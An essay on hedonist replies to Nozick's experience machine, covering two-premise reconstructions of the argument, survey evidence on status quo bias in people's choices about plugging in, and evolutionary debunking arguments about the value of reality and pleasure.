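# Hedonist replies to Nozick's experience machine and what they imply for digital bliss

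## Nozick's machine and the argument against hedonism

The experience machine is an imaginary device that would give a person any experiences they wanted, and the person would believe those experiences were real. Robert Nozick described it in *The Experience Machine*, a short section of his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Philosophers have used it mainly against hedonism, the view that how well a life goes for the person living it depends only on its pleasures and pains. For decades, most philosophers thought the machine refuted hedonism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, Dan Weijers found twenty-eight scholars who wrote that it refutes hedonism and similar theories, and his list was not exhaustive. Roger Crisp's *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2006) traced hedonism's decline to the machine and to the much older objection that hedonism is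 a "philosophy of swine", which reduces all value to a single common denominator.

### What hedonists hold

Well-being is how good a life is for the person who lives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* (2001) defines it as what is "non-instrumentally or ultimately good for a person". This excludes money, which is good only for what it brings. Well-being is also distinct from how moral, admirable or useful a life is, since a great benefactor may be miserable.

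Hedonism is a theory of what well-being consists in. Crisp's *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality* divides it into two claims, that pleasure is the only thing good for any being and that pleasure is good only because it is pleasant. "Pain" in this literature covers every kind of unpleasant experience. Hedonists can agree that winning a Nobel Prize improves a life, but they hold that it does so only through its effects on how the winner feels.

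Hedonism appeals to a common intuition. Many people feel that nothing can benefit or harm someone unless it changes how their experience feels. Anything else, as Ben Bramble (2016) puts it in *The Experience Machine*, does not "touch" the person in the way a benefit or a harm must. Philosophers call this thought the experience requirement, and accepting it brings a person fairly close to hedonism.

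Hedonism about well-being is distinct from claims about how people act or ought to act. Psychological hedonism is the claim that human beings always pursue what they think will give them the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, and Crisp (2016), in *Theories of Well-being*, sets it aside as a different subject. Egoism is the claim that each person ought to do whatever is best for themselves. A hedonist can reject egoism and think that people should often give up their own pleasure for the sake of others. Hedonistic utilitarianism combines hedonism with the moral claim that we ought to bring about as much well-being as possible, counting everyone's. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a hedonistic utilitarian would normally have to refuse the machine, because by staying outside she might persuade two other people to plug in, and two blissful lives add more to the total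 than her one. Her refusal would be no evidence about whether the machine would have been good for her, which is the only question that matters to Nozick's argument.

### The machine in 1974 and in 1989

In the 1974 text, a person floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, thinking and feeling that she is writing a great novel, making a friend, or reading an interesting book. Nozick asks whether she should plug in for life. She programs two years of experiences at a time from a large library based on research into other people's lives, then comes out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next batch. While she is in the tank, she does not know that she is there. Other people can plug in too, so she need not stay outside to look after them.

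Nozick gives three reasons for refusing to plug in. People want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is "an indeterminate blob", neither brave nor cowardly, kind nor unkind. He calls plugging in "a kind of suicide". Finally, the machine confines its users to a man-made reality, with no contact with anything deeper. He then imagines further machines to meet these objections. A transformation machine would make its users into whatever sort of person they wished to be, and a result machine would produce any result in the world that they would have produced themselves. He thinks people would still hold back, and suggests that they want to live their own lives, in contact with reality.

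Nozick returned to the machine in *The Examined Life* (1989) and changed the terms. The user can now program the rest of her life at once. On entering, she forgets that she chose to enter, so the thought of where her pleasures come from cannot spoil them. An optional random device keeps her from knowing what will happen next. Friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy provide the machines, and, as before, everyone may use them.

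Some of these changes matter. When Weijers tested the 1974 wording, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, 9 percent of the people who declined gave a reason such as that getting out every two years would be depressing. A hedonist can accept that reason without embarrassment, since it is about displeasure. The 1989 wording removes it. (The same entry describes the 1974 offer as one of two years only, but Nozick asked about a lifetime in both texts.)

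The later text is also clearer about what is at issue, which Nozick calls "a question of value". He asks whether life on the machine would be the very best life, or tie for best, not whether it would beat a life of torture, and he has no objection to a short visit. He adds a case without a machine, in which a contented person's friends and critics secretly sneer at his work, his spouse is unfaithful and his children detest him. Few people would want that life for their own children, however good it felt. Nozick concludes that connection to reality is important whether or not we desire it. He would find the machine less objectionable, but still objectionable, if everybody were in the same tank and shared an illusion.

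### Bramble's two premises

Bramble reduces the objection to two premises and a conclusion:

1. It would not be best for a person to plug in.
2. If hedonism is true, it would be best for a person to plug in.
3. So hedonism is false.

In *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, Jennifer Hawkins (2016) reports that many of her students answer Nozick by pointing to people with terrible lives, such as a homeless orphan in a slum, for whom the machine might be a good option. She finds this reasonable, but it doesn't undermine the argument, because Premise 1 is only that the machine life is not the *best* life. Someone who counts happiness as one good among several can still rank the machine life above many real ones.

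Neither premise is about what anyone would choose. But both of Nozick's texts ask the reader to choose, and several philosophers have taken him to argue that we would not plug in and that our refusal makes plugging in not best for us. That would be a poor argument. People can want what is not worth wanting, and the argument assumes that well-being consists in getting what one wants, which hedonists deny. Nozick explicitly rejected this reasoning in 1989. On Bramble's reading, the question "would you plug in?" is an intuition pump, whose only role is to bring vividly to readers' minds the judgement that the machine would not be best for them. Nozick has no further argument for premise 1 and relies on people finding it obvious, as even some philosophers sympathetic to hedonism do.

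Hawkins shows why refusing the machine is poor evidence against hedonism. She writes that she would refuse because she would never learn what became of the people she loves, and she would want to know even if knowing did her no good. A hedonist can reply that her refusal comes from love or curiosity and so doesn't show what is good for her. To rule this out, a critic would have to separate people's self-interested reasons from their other reasons, which requires already having a theory of well-being.

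The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry instead reconstructs the argument as an inference to the best explanation: a great many people care about reality for its own sake, and the best explanation is that it is valuable for its own sake. The difference matters when considering psychological explanations of why people refuse the machine, such as status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is how things already are. If the argument is an inference from what people prefer, a good rival explanation weakens it. On Bramble's version, Nozick could grant that bias explains every refusal, and the critic would still have to show that bias also explains the judgement in premise 1. Bramble's version fits the 1989 text better and is harder for a hedonist to answer.

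The two-premise argument may not fit the 1974 text. In *What We Learn from the Experience Machine* (2011), Fred Feldman calls the original passage "a kind of Rorschach test for readers", in which different people find different arguments. He points out that Nozick does not mention welfare, well-being or intrinsic value there. Nozick writes about what "matters to us" and what we would choose, which sounds more like psychology than a theory of the good. The end of the passage, where Nozick turns to animals, gives Feldman some support. Nozick says we cannot claim that only an animal's felt experiences limit what we may do to it until we know what matters to people besides their experiences, and know that it does not apply to animals too. Bramble replies that Feldman's case rests on the 1974 text alone, and that Feldman himself admits that Nozick's later remarks tend the other way. Feldman may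 well be right about the original four paragraphs, but the strength of the two-premise argument does not depend on when Nozick first had it in mind.

### Two lives that feel the same

The argument so far is the choice version, about whether someone now living in reality should plug in. Crisp devised a comparison version, which sets two lives side by side. P has a pleasant, rich and autonomous life. She writes a great novel, makes important scientific discoveries, and is brave, witty and loving. Q is attached to an experience machine from birth until death and has exactly the same experiences as P, moment by moment. A hedonist has to say that the two lives are equally good for P and Q. Most people seem to think P's is better. Crisp did not intend the case to refute hedonism. It appears in a chapter of *Reasons and the Good* (2006) that defends the view, according to Chris Heathwood's review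 of the book.

Eden Lin (2015) is the comparison's main defender, in *How to Use the Experience Machine*. He argues that the real life is higher in welfare than its twin in the machine, that it would not be if hedonism were true, and that hedonism is therefore false. In his version, as Weijers and Nicholls (2018) describe it, nobody cares about or depends on the person in the machine, so concern for an abandoned family does not affect the judgment. Lin sees several advantages in the comparison. Because the two lives differ only in their relation to reality, any difference in value must come from that relation. Status quo bias does not arise, because no one is leaving a familiar life for a strange one. The argument also does not depend on whether we would or should plug in. Hawkins, who retells the case with twin girls, adds that worries about a breakdown matter less because both lives are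 already over and the machine worked. Still, Lin claims only that the comparison gives some reason to reject hedonism, not a decisive one.

Bramble thinks the change makes the objection much weaker. He finds it far more plausible that two lives which feel identical throughout are equal in well-being than that someone halfway through a life would do best to plug in. In the choice version, a hedonist must say that the machine life is better than a decent real one, whatever the person leaves behind, while the comparison version only requires her to say that the two lives are equally good, and Q never had any sign that something was missing. Bramble would keep the person with a life under way and remove only the choice. He would suppose that the machine in fact never fails and ask directly whether being on it would be best for her, or for a friend or a stranger.

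In *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems* (2018), Weijers and Nicholls raise a further worry about the comparison, which they call the "freebie problem". P's life offers everything that Q's does, plus contact with reality. Nobody can be completely certain that hedonism is true, so even a convinced hedonist would be foolish to turn down the extra, and a preference for P's life need not show that anyone values reality. This seriously weakens the evidence from a survey that Rowland published in 2017. More than 90 percent of his respondents said that a stranger should choose the real life over an equally pleasant one in the machine, but the survey didn't let them answer that the two were equal. The problem is less serious for Lin, who asks which life is higher in welfare, not which to pick. A person can choose the real life as a hedge and still judge the two lives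 equal in welfare. It is hard to say how well people keep those questions apart.

### Where a hedonist can push back

Most hedonist replies discount the judgement behind the argument rather than dispute its logic. Matthew Silverstein (2000), in *In Defense of Happiness*, argues that our judgements about well-being follow our desires, and that we acquire a desire for contact with reality because having it tends to make us happy. Crisp suspects that evolution favoured people who cared about honesty and accomplishment. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer answer the comparison version by arguing that we rank P's life higher on moral grounds, because P contributes to the world and Q does not, and mistake this for a judgement about P's good. This objection is fair when P makes scientific discoveries, but it has less force in a smaller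 case such as Hawkins's twins, one of whom visits Japan while the other only seems to, because the real trip need not benefit anyone else.

A few philosophers deny premise 2 instead. Feldman proposes a truth-adjusted hedonism, on which a pleasure adds more to well-being when the person takes it in something true, so most pleasures in the machine would count for less. Lin doubts that this is hedonism at all, and by Crisp's definition it is not, because something besides pleasantness would help to make a pleasure good. Bramble considers whether erasing the memory of the choice might end the person's existence, which would take Nozick's remark about suicide literally. He sets this aside because someone could plug you in while you slept, with no memory to erase, and that would still not seem best for you. He suggests instead that the machine could not supply the full pleasures of love and friendship.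 This does not answer the comparison version, in which Q by stipulation has every experience that P has, but Bramble is readier to call those lives equal anyway.

The remaining option is to accept that hedonism ranks the machine life highest and that this ranking is correct, as Torbjörn Tännsjö does. Hedonists who accept this can still understand why people refuse the machine, since people may care more about other things than about their own well-being.

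## Does status quo bias explain the refusal to plug in?

Someone who refuses to plug into Nozick's machine may only be objecting to the change, and several philosophers think this status quo bias explains many of the refusals. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue for this view in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), and de Lazari-Radek makes the case again in Polish, partly in the same words, in *O dwóch zarzutach przeciwko hedonizmowi* (2016).

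Her first piece of evidence is an experiment with coffee mugs that Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler describe. One group of students received mugs, which they could sell. A second group received no mugs and said how much money they would want instead of one. The first group asked for more than twice as much. Both groups were in effect choosing between a mug and money, and the main difference was that the first group already had the mug. Kahneman and Amos Tversky call the tendency behind this loss aversion, which means that losing something feels worse than gaining the same thing feels good.

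Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, adds a simpler case. Students received either a mug or a chocolate bar for filling in a survey, and could swap it for the other at no cost. Only about 10 percent swapped, although the gifts were assigned at random and so about half the students would be expected to prefer the other one.

Nozick asks readers to trade the life they already have, including their friends and plans, for another. If they weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains, they might refuse a better life even if they place no value on living in reality.

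### Waking up in the machine

Adam Kolber proposed a test for status quo bias in 1994. Suppose you are already in an experience machine, and someone offers to let you out. Most people should want to leave if they refuse Nozick's offer because they value reality, but stay if they refuse it because they prefer what they are used to.

Joshua Greene turned this into a story in a 2001 conference talk, which de Lazari-Radek quotes. You wake in a white room in the year 2659 with something metal fixed to your head. A woman in a white coat explains that the life you know is a programme you chose about forty years ago, and that her company wakes its clients every ten years to check that they are satisfied. You have said yes three times already. If you say yes again, you will forget the conversation and go back to your friends and projects.

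Felipe De Brigard tested the idea on students in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). In his version, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a man comes to your door and apologises for a mix-up. He says that your brain is plugged into an experience machine and that your whole life so far has been a computer program, then asks whether you would like to be unplugged. Different groups of students heard different descriptions of the life outside the machine.

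| What the visitor says about real life | Would stay in the machine | Would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 54% |
| You are in a maximum-security prison | 87% | 13% |
| You are a multimillionaire in Monaco | 50% | 50% |
| It is completely different from the life you know | 59% | 41% |

The groups were very small, and only the prison made a large difference. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018) reports 24 students per condition, so the first and third rows differ by a single student. De Lazari-Radek finds it telling that slightly fewer people wanted to leave when promised Monaco than when given no information, but a difference of one student is too small to support that inference. She also takes the fourth row as a sign of status quo bias, because fewer people left once they knew how unfamiliar real life would be. In groups of about this size, that gap is about three students,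 which chance could easily produce.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports that the share of people choosing reality fell to 13 percent when they imagined already being in the machine, but it doesn't mention that this figure comes from the prison case. In that case, three of 24 students chose a maximum-security cell over a pleasant illusion. When the visitor said nothing about what real life was like, a slight majority chose reality.

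De Brigard did not give his students Nozick's original 1974 case, but Weijers (2013) gave it to 79 first-year students in New Zealand, and 66 of them, about 84 percent, preferred reality. If familiarity were the whole explanation, about as many people should choose to stay in the machine when it is what they are used to. In De Brigard's study, 46 percent did, or 59 percent with the extra warning. Basil Smith (2011), who used a similar warning and a more varied sample from two countries, got 71 percent. The samples and wordings differ too much for a precise comparison, but the gap suggests that something besides familiarity keeps people in reality. That could be distrust of the technology, for instance, rather than the value of reality.

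Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that the reversed case is also biased, this time toward the machine, because it is now the familiar option. De Brigard's results are good evidence that familiarity can affect people's answers, but they can't show what people would prefer without its influence.

### Friends, or familiarity?

Smith objected that someone who leaves De Brigard's machine loses everyone she knows, while Nozick's 1974 text doesn't make clear whether a user would still seem to have her friends. So people may stay in De Brigard's machine for the sake of their relationships. Weijers accepts that this probably exaggerates the bias in De Brigard's results, though he thinks some bias remains.

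Weijers later tested the point directly in a 2018 survey. One group of 140 American adults read about a machine that offers vastly more enjoyable experiences, including time with improved versions of their favourite people. Asked to ignore the effects on others and say what would be best for themselves, 42 percent said they should accept. A second group of 101 read the same text with the added detail that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own. In this group, 68 percent said they should accept.

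Weijers concludes that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable to people. But a hedonist would also expect some of this shift, since a world that all your friends have left is lonelier. The survey still makes it doubtful that an abstract attachment to "reality" explains most refusals. Many people seem to want something narrower, contact with particular people, though hedonism doesn't count even that as valuable in itself.

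Philosophers also disagree about whether preferring the life one has is a mistake. Psychologists can define the bias neutrally, as Xiao, Piara and colleagues do in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, where it is a general preference for sticking with a previously chosen option. The philosophers who use the bias against Nozick also claim that this preference is irrational, and their argument depends on that claim. Nebel, in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, argues that the preference is sometimes fully rational, because it may be reasonable to favour valuable things that already exist over possible replacements.

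Weijers considers a similar objection, that people in the reversed case stay because they reasonably value the relationships they have. He calls this "great news" for hedonists because it would mean that a life needn't be real to be worth keeping. But the objection still seems to count against hedonism. If it is reasonable to keep these friends when others would be just as enjoyable, then something other than pleasure matters, and a person outside the machine could refuse to plug in for the same reason. A hedonist would do better to argue that the preference is irrational, or at least that it has nothing to do with the person's own good.

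### Choosing for a stranger

Weijers's main attempt at a fair test is a scenario about a stranger called Boris. Boris has just learned that he has spent half his life in reality and half in an experience machine, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one for the rest of his life, and he will forget having chosen. Weijers asks respondents to ignore the effects on everyone else and say which choice is best for Boris himself. Neither life is the status quo for Boris, and respondents may be less attached to a stranger's life than to their own.

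About 55 percent chose the machine, compared with 16 percent who would enter Nozick's. (Rowland reports 82 respondents, but Weijers's own notes give 77.) De Lazari-Radek treats this result and De Brigard's together as strong evidence that Nozick's thought experiment distorts our answers.

The difference of about 40 percentage points is good evidence of distortion, but status quo bias may be only a modest part of that distortion. In his 2018 talk, Weijers breaks the difference into three steps: removing irrelevant features of Nozick's story accounts for 16 points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself for 12, and giving the stranger a past split evenly between the machine and reality for another 12. Only the last step changes the status quo. A 2011 run produced a similar gap for that step: 75 of 124 people chose the machine for a stranger with a mixed past, and 45 of 93 for a stranger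 without one. Even these 12 points may overstate the bias, because readers of the mixed-past version also learn that the stranger, Boris, had nearly all his best times in the machine.

The irrelevant features matter at least as much. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that about a third of the students who refused Nozick's machine gave reasons that the thought experiment rules out, such as a fear that the machine would malfunction. Training in philosophy doesn't seem to help much. Guido Löhr (2018) presented several versions of the thought experiment to philosophers and laypeople, and the philosophers' answers were only slightly more consistent across versions. Among those who chose reality, 46 percent of the philosophers and 39 percent of the laypeople had ignored a stipulation or imagined something not in the story, as when one philosopher wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband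 and son."

Hindriks and Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a pill, and the share of people who accepted rose from 29 percent to 53 percent. A pill is less alarming than a tank and electrodes, but the encyclopedia entry includes a fair objection to the comparison. The pill changes how people feel but not how they perceive the world. Someone who takes it still meets real friends and does real work, so her choice is between pleasure and having feelings that suit her situation. The result therefore can't show that people would give up reality if the technology were less frightening.

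Bramble argues that a bias in what we choose does not undermine our judgement about well-being. This is a strong reply to De Brigard, whose students said what they would choose, but a weaker one to Weijers, who asked what was best for Boris. Changing the status quo shifted Weijers's respondents' judgements about what was best for him, though only by about 12 points. Bramble allows that a bias could distort judgements about well-being too, and Weijers's surveys are some evidence that it does.

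### What an even split can show

If Weijers has removed most of the bias, opinion on Boris is roughly even, though with 77 respondents the margin of error is about 11 points either way. This counts against the claim that nearly everybody finds the machine life worse, but it doesn't support hedonism. By stipulation, the machine gives Boris a vastly more enjoyable life, so a hedonist has to say that it is clearly better for him, and almost half of the respondents disagreed.

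Those who chose the machine need not be hedonists either. Rowland describes a view he calls pleasure-weighted non-hedonism, on which contact with reality is good for us in itself but pleasure matters more. Someone who holds this view would send Boris into the machine because the gain in pleasure is so large. Rowland thinks De Brigard's results suggest that many people hold it, since far more participants chose to stay in the machine when the alternative was prison than when it was Monaco. But people who cared only about pleasure would answer the same way, so the results are consistent with the view but don't show how common it is.

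De Lazari-Radek is careful about most of this, noting that De Brigard's groups were small and that his students did not seem to be maximising pleasure. She says she is trying only to show that two common objections to hedonism may rest on unreliable intuitions, not to prove hedonism. Weijers likewise says that hedonism would still face other objections if Nozick's argument failed.

She is wrong to suggest that Weijers's results cast doubt on whether most people, in Crisp's comparison version, really rank the real life above a life with the same experiences in the machine. Weijers's machine offers much more pleasure than reality, so the results don't show how people rank the two lives when the pleasure is equal. Finding that out required asking people about that case.

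### When the pleasure is equal

Rowland surveyed 81 people recruited online. He rewrote the story of Boris so that half of Boris's best experiences had happened in the machine and half in real life, and both futures would be equally long and happy. The machine would not break down. Boris had no default option, because he would die if he chose neither. Seventy-three people said that Boris should choose real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had either ticked the wrong box or believed that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

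The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says that the lack of a "no difference" box severely undermines the study. Rowland anticipated this objection. He asked people to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 wrote that the choice made no difference. Most of the others wrote that reality matters in itself. Indifferent people should also have split about evenly between the two boxes. This is a good answer to the objection, and the entry doesn't discuss it.

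Rowland's form doesn't fully solve the freebie problem that Weijers and Nicholls raise. Suppose a woman is 95 percent sure that hedonism is true, and both of Boris's futures score 7 out of 10 for pleasure. Suppose also that contact with reality is worth 2 more points if hedonism is false. For her, the expected value of the real life is 7 + (0.05 × 2), or 7.1, and that of the machine life is 7, so she should tick "real life". Someone who is certain that hedonism is false and values the real life at 9 should also tick "real life", so the form records the same answer from both.

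Offering extra pleasure in the machine would distinguish the two women. The first should choose the machine if it offers more than 0.1 points of extra pleasure, and the second should do so only if it offers more than 2. A small but noticeable increase, say half a point, would separate near-certain hedonists from people who give reality substantial weight. Rowland's survey offered no extra pleasure, and Weijers's offered so much that even many non-hedonists would accept.

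How far this weakens Rowland's result depends on whether his respondents were hedging. Few people taking an online survey are likely to have worked out an expected value, and someone who was hedging would not usually explain that reality matters in itself. But Weijers warns that people often make up reasons for verdicts they reached by instinct. The result is still some evidence that most people see value in reality when they give up nothing for it, though it can't show how much value they see or that they are right.

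Weijers and Nicholls also apply the freebie problem to the rival theory that a life goes well only when the person's desires are satisfied. If two lives satisfied desires equally and one was far happier, even a firm believer in that theory should pick the happier one to be safe. So a hedonist who uses the freebie problem against Rowland can't use the same kind of comparison to show that pleasure matters. The objection also comes mostly from one group of researchers. Lorenzo Buscicchi, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, was Weijers's doctoral student. *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure* (Buscicchi 2021) relies on the freebie problem to dismiss the comparison version.

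More recent work hasn't settled the matter. Kelly Inglis (2021) asked people at a Chinese university about a world in which every sentient being is plugged into a machine that gives constant pure pleasure without a simulated world. Only 5.3 percent called it a good future that we should want to achieve. But what makes a good future for the world is a different question from what is good for one person, and respondents may have brought in moral objections. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still attributes the original refusals to status quo bias, and now also to risk aversion.

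Weijers and Nicholls propose a better experiment. Respondents would read about two people whose lives were very different from their own, one who spent a whole life in a perfectly working machine and had very positive experiences, and another who lived in reality and had slightly positive ones. They would then rate how good each life was for the person who lived it, from 1 to 10, so they would not have to choose between the lives and could rate them equally. Weijers and Nicholls argue that unless the vast majority rate the machine life higher, it is reasonable to believe that hedonism is false. The 55 percent for Boris's machine would fall clearly short of this demanding standard, although Weijers had earlier concluded that such results neither refute nor support theories like hedonism. His earlier conclusion seems safer, since evenly divided intuitions are weak evidence for either side.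 But hedonists still need to explain why so many people judge the far more pleasant life to be worse for Boris, even when neither life is his status quo.

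## Evolved values, and pleasures the machine may not give

If familiarity can't fully explain why people judge life in the machine to be worse, hedonists need another explanation. Some offer a debunking argument, arguing that people would make this judgement whether or not it was true. Roger Crisp points to human evolution, and Matthew Silverstein to how each person's desires develop. Ben Bramble, also a hedonist, questions both explanations and argues that the machine might be less pleasant than Nozick supposes.

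### Why people might value truth and achievement anyway

Crisp's argument begins with hunter-gatherers. It comes from his book *Reasons and the Good*, and Fletcher (2007), in *Wrongness, Welfarism and Evolution*, quotes its main steps. In outline:

1. Hunters who brought back more food received a larger share of it, along with esteem and status.
2. People who felt that accomplishment mattered in itself would probably have hunted better, and so gained more of these rewards.
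3. People who valued honesty and genuineness were harder to deceive and understood the world better, which also helped them to survive.
4. We are descended from these people and tend to share their values.
5. We would therefore value accomplishment and authenticity even if neither were good for us, so the fact that we value them is weak evidence that they are.

Crisp admits that this story does not by itself debunk the value of accomplishment, but he thinks it casts doubt on it. He asks whether our attachment to accomplishment might be "a kind of collective bad faith".

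Crisp, in *Perfectionism and Hedonism*, gives a version based on culture. People who aim only at pleasure tend to get less of it, which philosophers call the paradox of hedonism. Someone who believes that accomplishment matters in itself may try harder than a hedonist would, and enjoy life more as a result. A culture could therefore come to teach non-hedonistic values because they produce pleasure. Crisp also imagines R, who writes a great novel out of a sense of duty to art but enjoys neither the writing nor the praise. He doubts that her life is good for her. This fairly challenges the view that accomplishment is good for people regardless of how they feel. It is a weaker challenge to the view that accomplishment benefits only those who enjoy it. On that view, R gains nothing from her novel, but a happy novelist still does better than her twin in the machine.

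Silverstein's version concerns a single lifetime. In *In Defense of Happiness* he draws on Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, who hold that we come to desire the things we associate with happiness. A student may take up philosophy because she enjoys it, and eventually want to do it for its own sake. The desire for contact with reality grows in the same way, because deception almost always ends in suffering. The desire to pursue happiness alone weakens, because people who act on it tend to end up unhappy. The machine is a rare case in which deception is pleasant and pursuing happiness directly works. Our desires developed in a world without such cases, so Silverstein thinks we shouldn't trust them here. Rawlette (2010) adds that treating other things as ends in themselves may be the best way to get pleasure in the actual world, so hedonists can endorse the habit.

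Silverstein goes further and argues that hedonism best explains why all our desires point towards happiness. This doesn't follow, because if happiness shapes our desires by reinforcing them, that already explains the pattern, whether or not happiness is the only good. He also says his case doesn't depend on happiness being the only source of desire, but this stronger conclusion seems to depend on it.

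De Lazari-Radek and Singer emphasise goals. De Lazari-Radek writes that our ancestors competed and cooperated for thousands of generations, and that to succeed they had to put larger goals ahead of immediate pleasures and pains. If everyone had a perfect machine, nobody would need to save for old age, educate their grandchildren or fight poverty. We can understand this and still feel that it would be wrong to give these goals up.

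That may explain some of the unease about a world in which everyone plugs in, but it fits the comparison version less well, because Q, who has spent her whole life in a machine, feels just as absorbed in her goals as P does in reality. De Lazari-Radek says only that it is hard to keep P's contribution to the world from influencing our judgement, not that it explains the whole judgement.

### From a desire to a judgement

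Bramble thinks these arguments deserve serious attention, but he asks how a desire turns into a judgement about well-being. Even if evolution or experience has given people a strong desire for contact with reality, it would still need explaining why they accept premise 1, that plugging in would not be best, about strangers as well as themselves. Someone can love climbing mountains without thinking that climbing is good for everyone. Silverstein says that our intuitions tend to reflect our desires, but he doesn't describe how this happens.

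Crisp's cultural version offers a better answer. Elsewhere in the chapter, he suggests that groups which placed special value on plants may have done better than groups which didn't, which could explain why some people think plants have a good of their own. Groups whose members praised honesty and achievement in one another may have done better too. If so, each generation could have taught the next the general judgement directly, without it having to develop from a private desire.

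This would also help with another of Bramble's challenges, that some people accept premise 1 without having the desires that are supposed to explain it. Bramble says he himself finds the premise highly intuitive but doubts that he wants contact with reality for its own sake. If culture passes on the judgement, he could have picked it up without the desire.

Bramble's report about himself is also weaker evidence than it looks. He argues in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* (2016) that people often misjudge their own feelings. One of his examples comes from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who sincerely denies being angry about the washing-up while his wife can see the anger in his face. If people can fail to notice their own anger, they can probably also fail to notice a desire for reality.

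### Does the value of pleasure escape?

Hedonists rely on some judgements about well-being themselves, so they also have to say which ones the debunking argument doesn't undermine. Fletcher argues that Crisp's reasoning works just as well against pleasure. Early humans who enjoyed eating, sex and learning about their surroundings would have left more descendants, and so would those who valued such pleasures. If an evolutionary origin casts doubt on the value of accomplishment, it should cast doubt on the value of pleasure too, and hedonists who apply the argument only to their opponents' beliefs are being selective.

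Kahane makes a similar charge against de Lazari-Radek and Singer in *Evolution and Impartiality* (2014). They argue that evolution undermines beliefs that favour oneself and one's family but leaves untouched the principle that everyone's good matters equally. Kahane replies that this principle gives no guidance until we know what is good for people. The belief that pain is bad is one of the easiest to explain by evolution, since animals that enjoyed injury would have had few descendants.

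De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that if evolution can debunk every theory of well-being, then none has an advantage on this score, and we return to our other reasons for preferring one. Kahane objects that debunking takes those reasons away. He imagines cult members who disagree about why their leader is great, then discover that all their opinions came from brainwashing. They should stop believing that he is great, not resume the argument. Kahane seems right, and a tie between theories would not help hedonists with the experience machine anyway, because they need evolution to count against the value of reality but not against the value of pleasure.

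Crisp's different answer comes from his dispute with de Lazari-Radek and Singer, who think that evolution debunks egoism but not universal benevolence. In *Rossian Pluralism, Egoism, and Pleasure*, Crisp (2016) replies that both principles can survive. He calls a belief self-evident if understanding it is enough to justify it, and he thinks such a belief can survive the discovery of its origin. If he learned that he believes 7 + 5 = 12 only because his ancestors had to share out food, he would go on believing it. He concludes that evolutionary arguments can expose unreflective reactions such as disgust but are "largely irrelevant to first-order normative ethics".

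This could protect the belief that pleasure is good, but it fits poorly with Crisp's own argument about the machine. Nozick and Lin still judged life in the machine to be worse after careful thought, so they can defend their judgement in the same way. In *Reasons and the Good*, Crisp faces a similar problem about favouring one's family, and answers that impartial concern is more stable under reflection. Fletcher points out that many people's partiality is stable under reflection too, and that evolution might have produced the stability as well as the belief.

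The most promising answer is Rawlette's argument in *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts* that we directly observe the goodness of pleasure and the badness of pain when we feel them. Evolution may explain why burns hurt, but someone with a burn doesn't need an inherited belief to know that the pain is bad. Nobody could observe the value of contact with reality in this way, because a life in the machine can feel exactly like a real one. If Rawlette is right, hedonists have a principled reason to treat beliefs about the value of pleasure differently from beliefs about the value of contact with reality.

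But Rawlette also holds that pleasant experiences are good by definition, and Crisp gives a reason to doubt this. He imagines an intelligent, well-informed ascetic who considers an enjoyable experience and finds it worthless. The ascetic may be mistaken, but he doesn't seem to misunderstand the word "pleasure". And even if we observe that pleasure is good, that doesn't show that nothing else is. Hedonists still have to discount the judgement that reality matters, and Crisp's evolutionary story gives only a moderate reason to do that.

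### Benefits that nobody feels

Bramble relies instead on the experience requirement, which rules out benefits and harms that leave a person's experience unchanged. If it is true, the likely explanation is that benefit and harm consist in changes to people's pleasures and pains. Many people don't find the requirement obvious, so Bramble offers them an argument:

1. If something could benefit or harm a person without affecting her experiences, it could do so after her death.
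2. Nothing can benefit or harm a person after her death.
3. So nothing can benefit or harm a person without affecting her experiences.

Bramble supports the second premise with artists such as Vincent van Gogh and Emily Dickinson, who longed for recognition and became famous only after they died. If fame after death could benefit them, he argues, then fame this great should mean their lives were not so unfortunate. Yet we still think of their lives as tragic. He admits that benefits after death might be real but always small, though he can't think of a principled reason why they would always be small.

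The first premise is plausible for fame, which can come after a person dies. It is much less plausible for contact with reality, because only a living person can know a friend or write a novel, even if an illusion of doing so would feel the same. So someone can agree that nothing benefits a person after death and still think that a real life is better than a machine life with the same experiences.

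Bramble also considers the view that a pleasure benefits someone only when it comes with something real, such as actual fame. He points out that, on this view, a person could become worse off by losing her fame without noticing, which violates the experience requirement. This objection won't trouble anyone who already doubts that requirement.

### Pleasures that depend on being loved

Bramble sets aside biases, fears and moral concerns, and still finds that plugging in doesn't seem best. So, unlike most hedonists, he accepts premise 1 and denies premise 2, that hedonism implies that plugging in would be best. He suggests that the machine may be unable to provide the full range of pleasures of love and friendship over many years.

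He argues that in real life, people who don't truly love you get small things wrong. They are too impatient or too patient, misread your mood, and miss chances to comfort you or make you laugh. They might get everything right by luck for a while, but hardly for decades. You may never realise that anything is missing, but your life will contain less pleasure.

This depends on the idea that people can be wrong about how pleasant their experience is. Bramble borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Haybron, in which a refrigerator's owner has stopped noticing its whine. When the whine stops, the owner feels relief and realises how unpleasant it was. Bramble thinks the pleasures of love are also easy to overlook, because they build up slowly, have no particular place in the body and require attention to the other person. So they may be much more intense than they seem.

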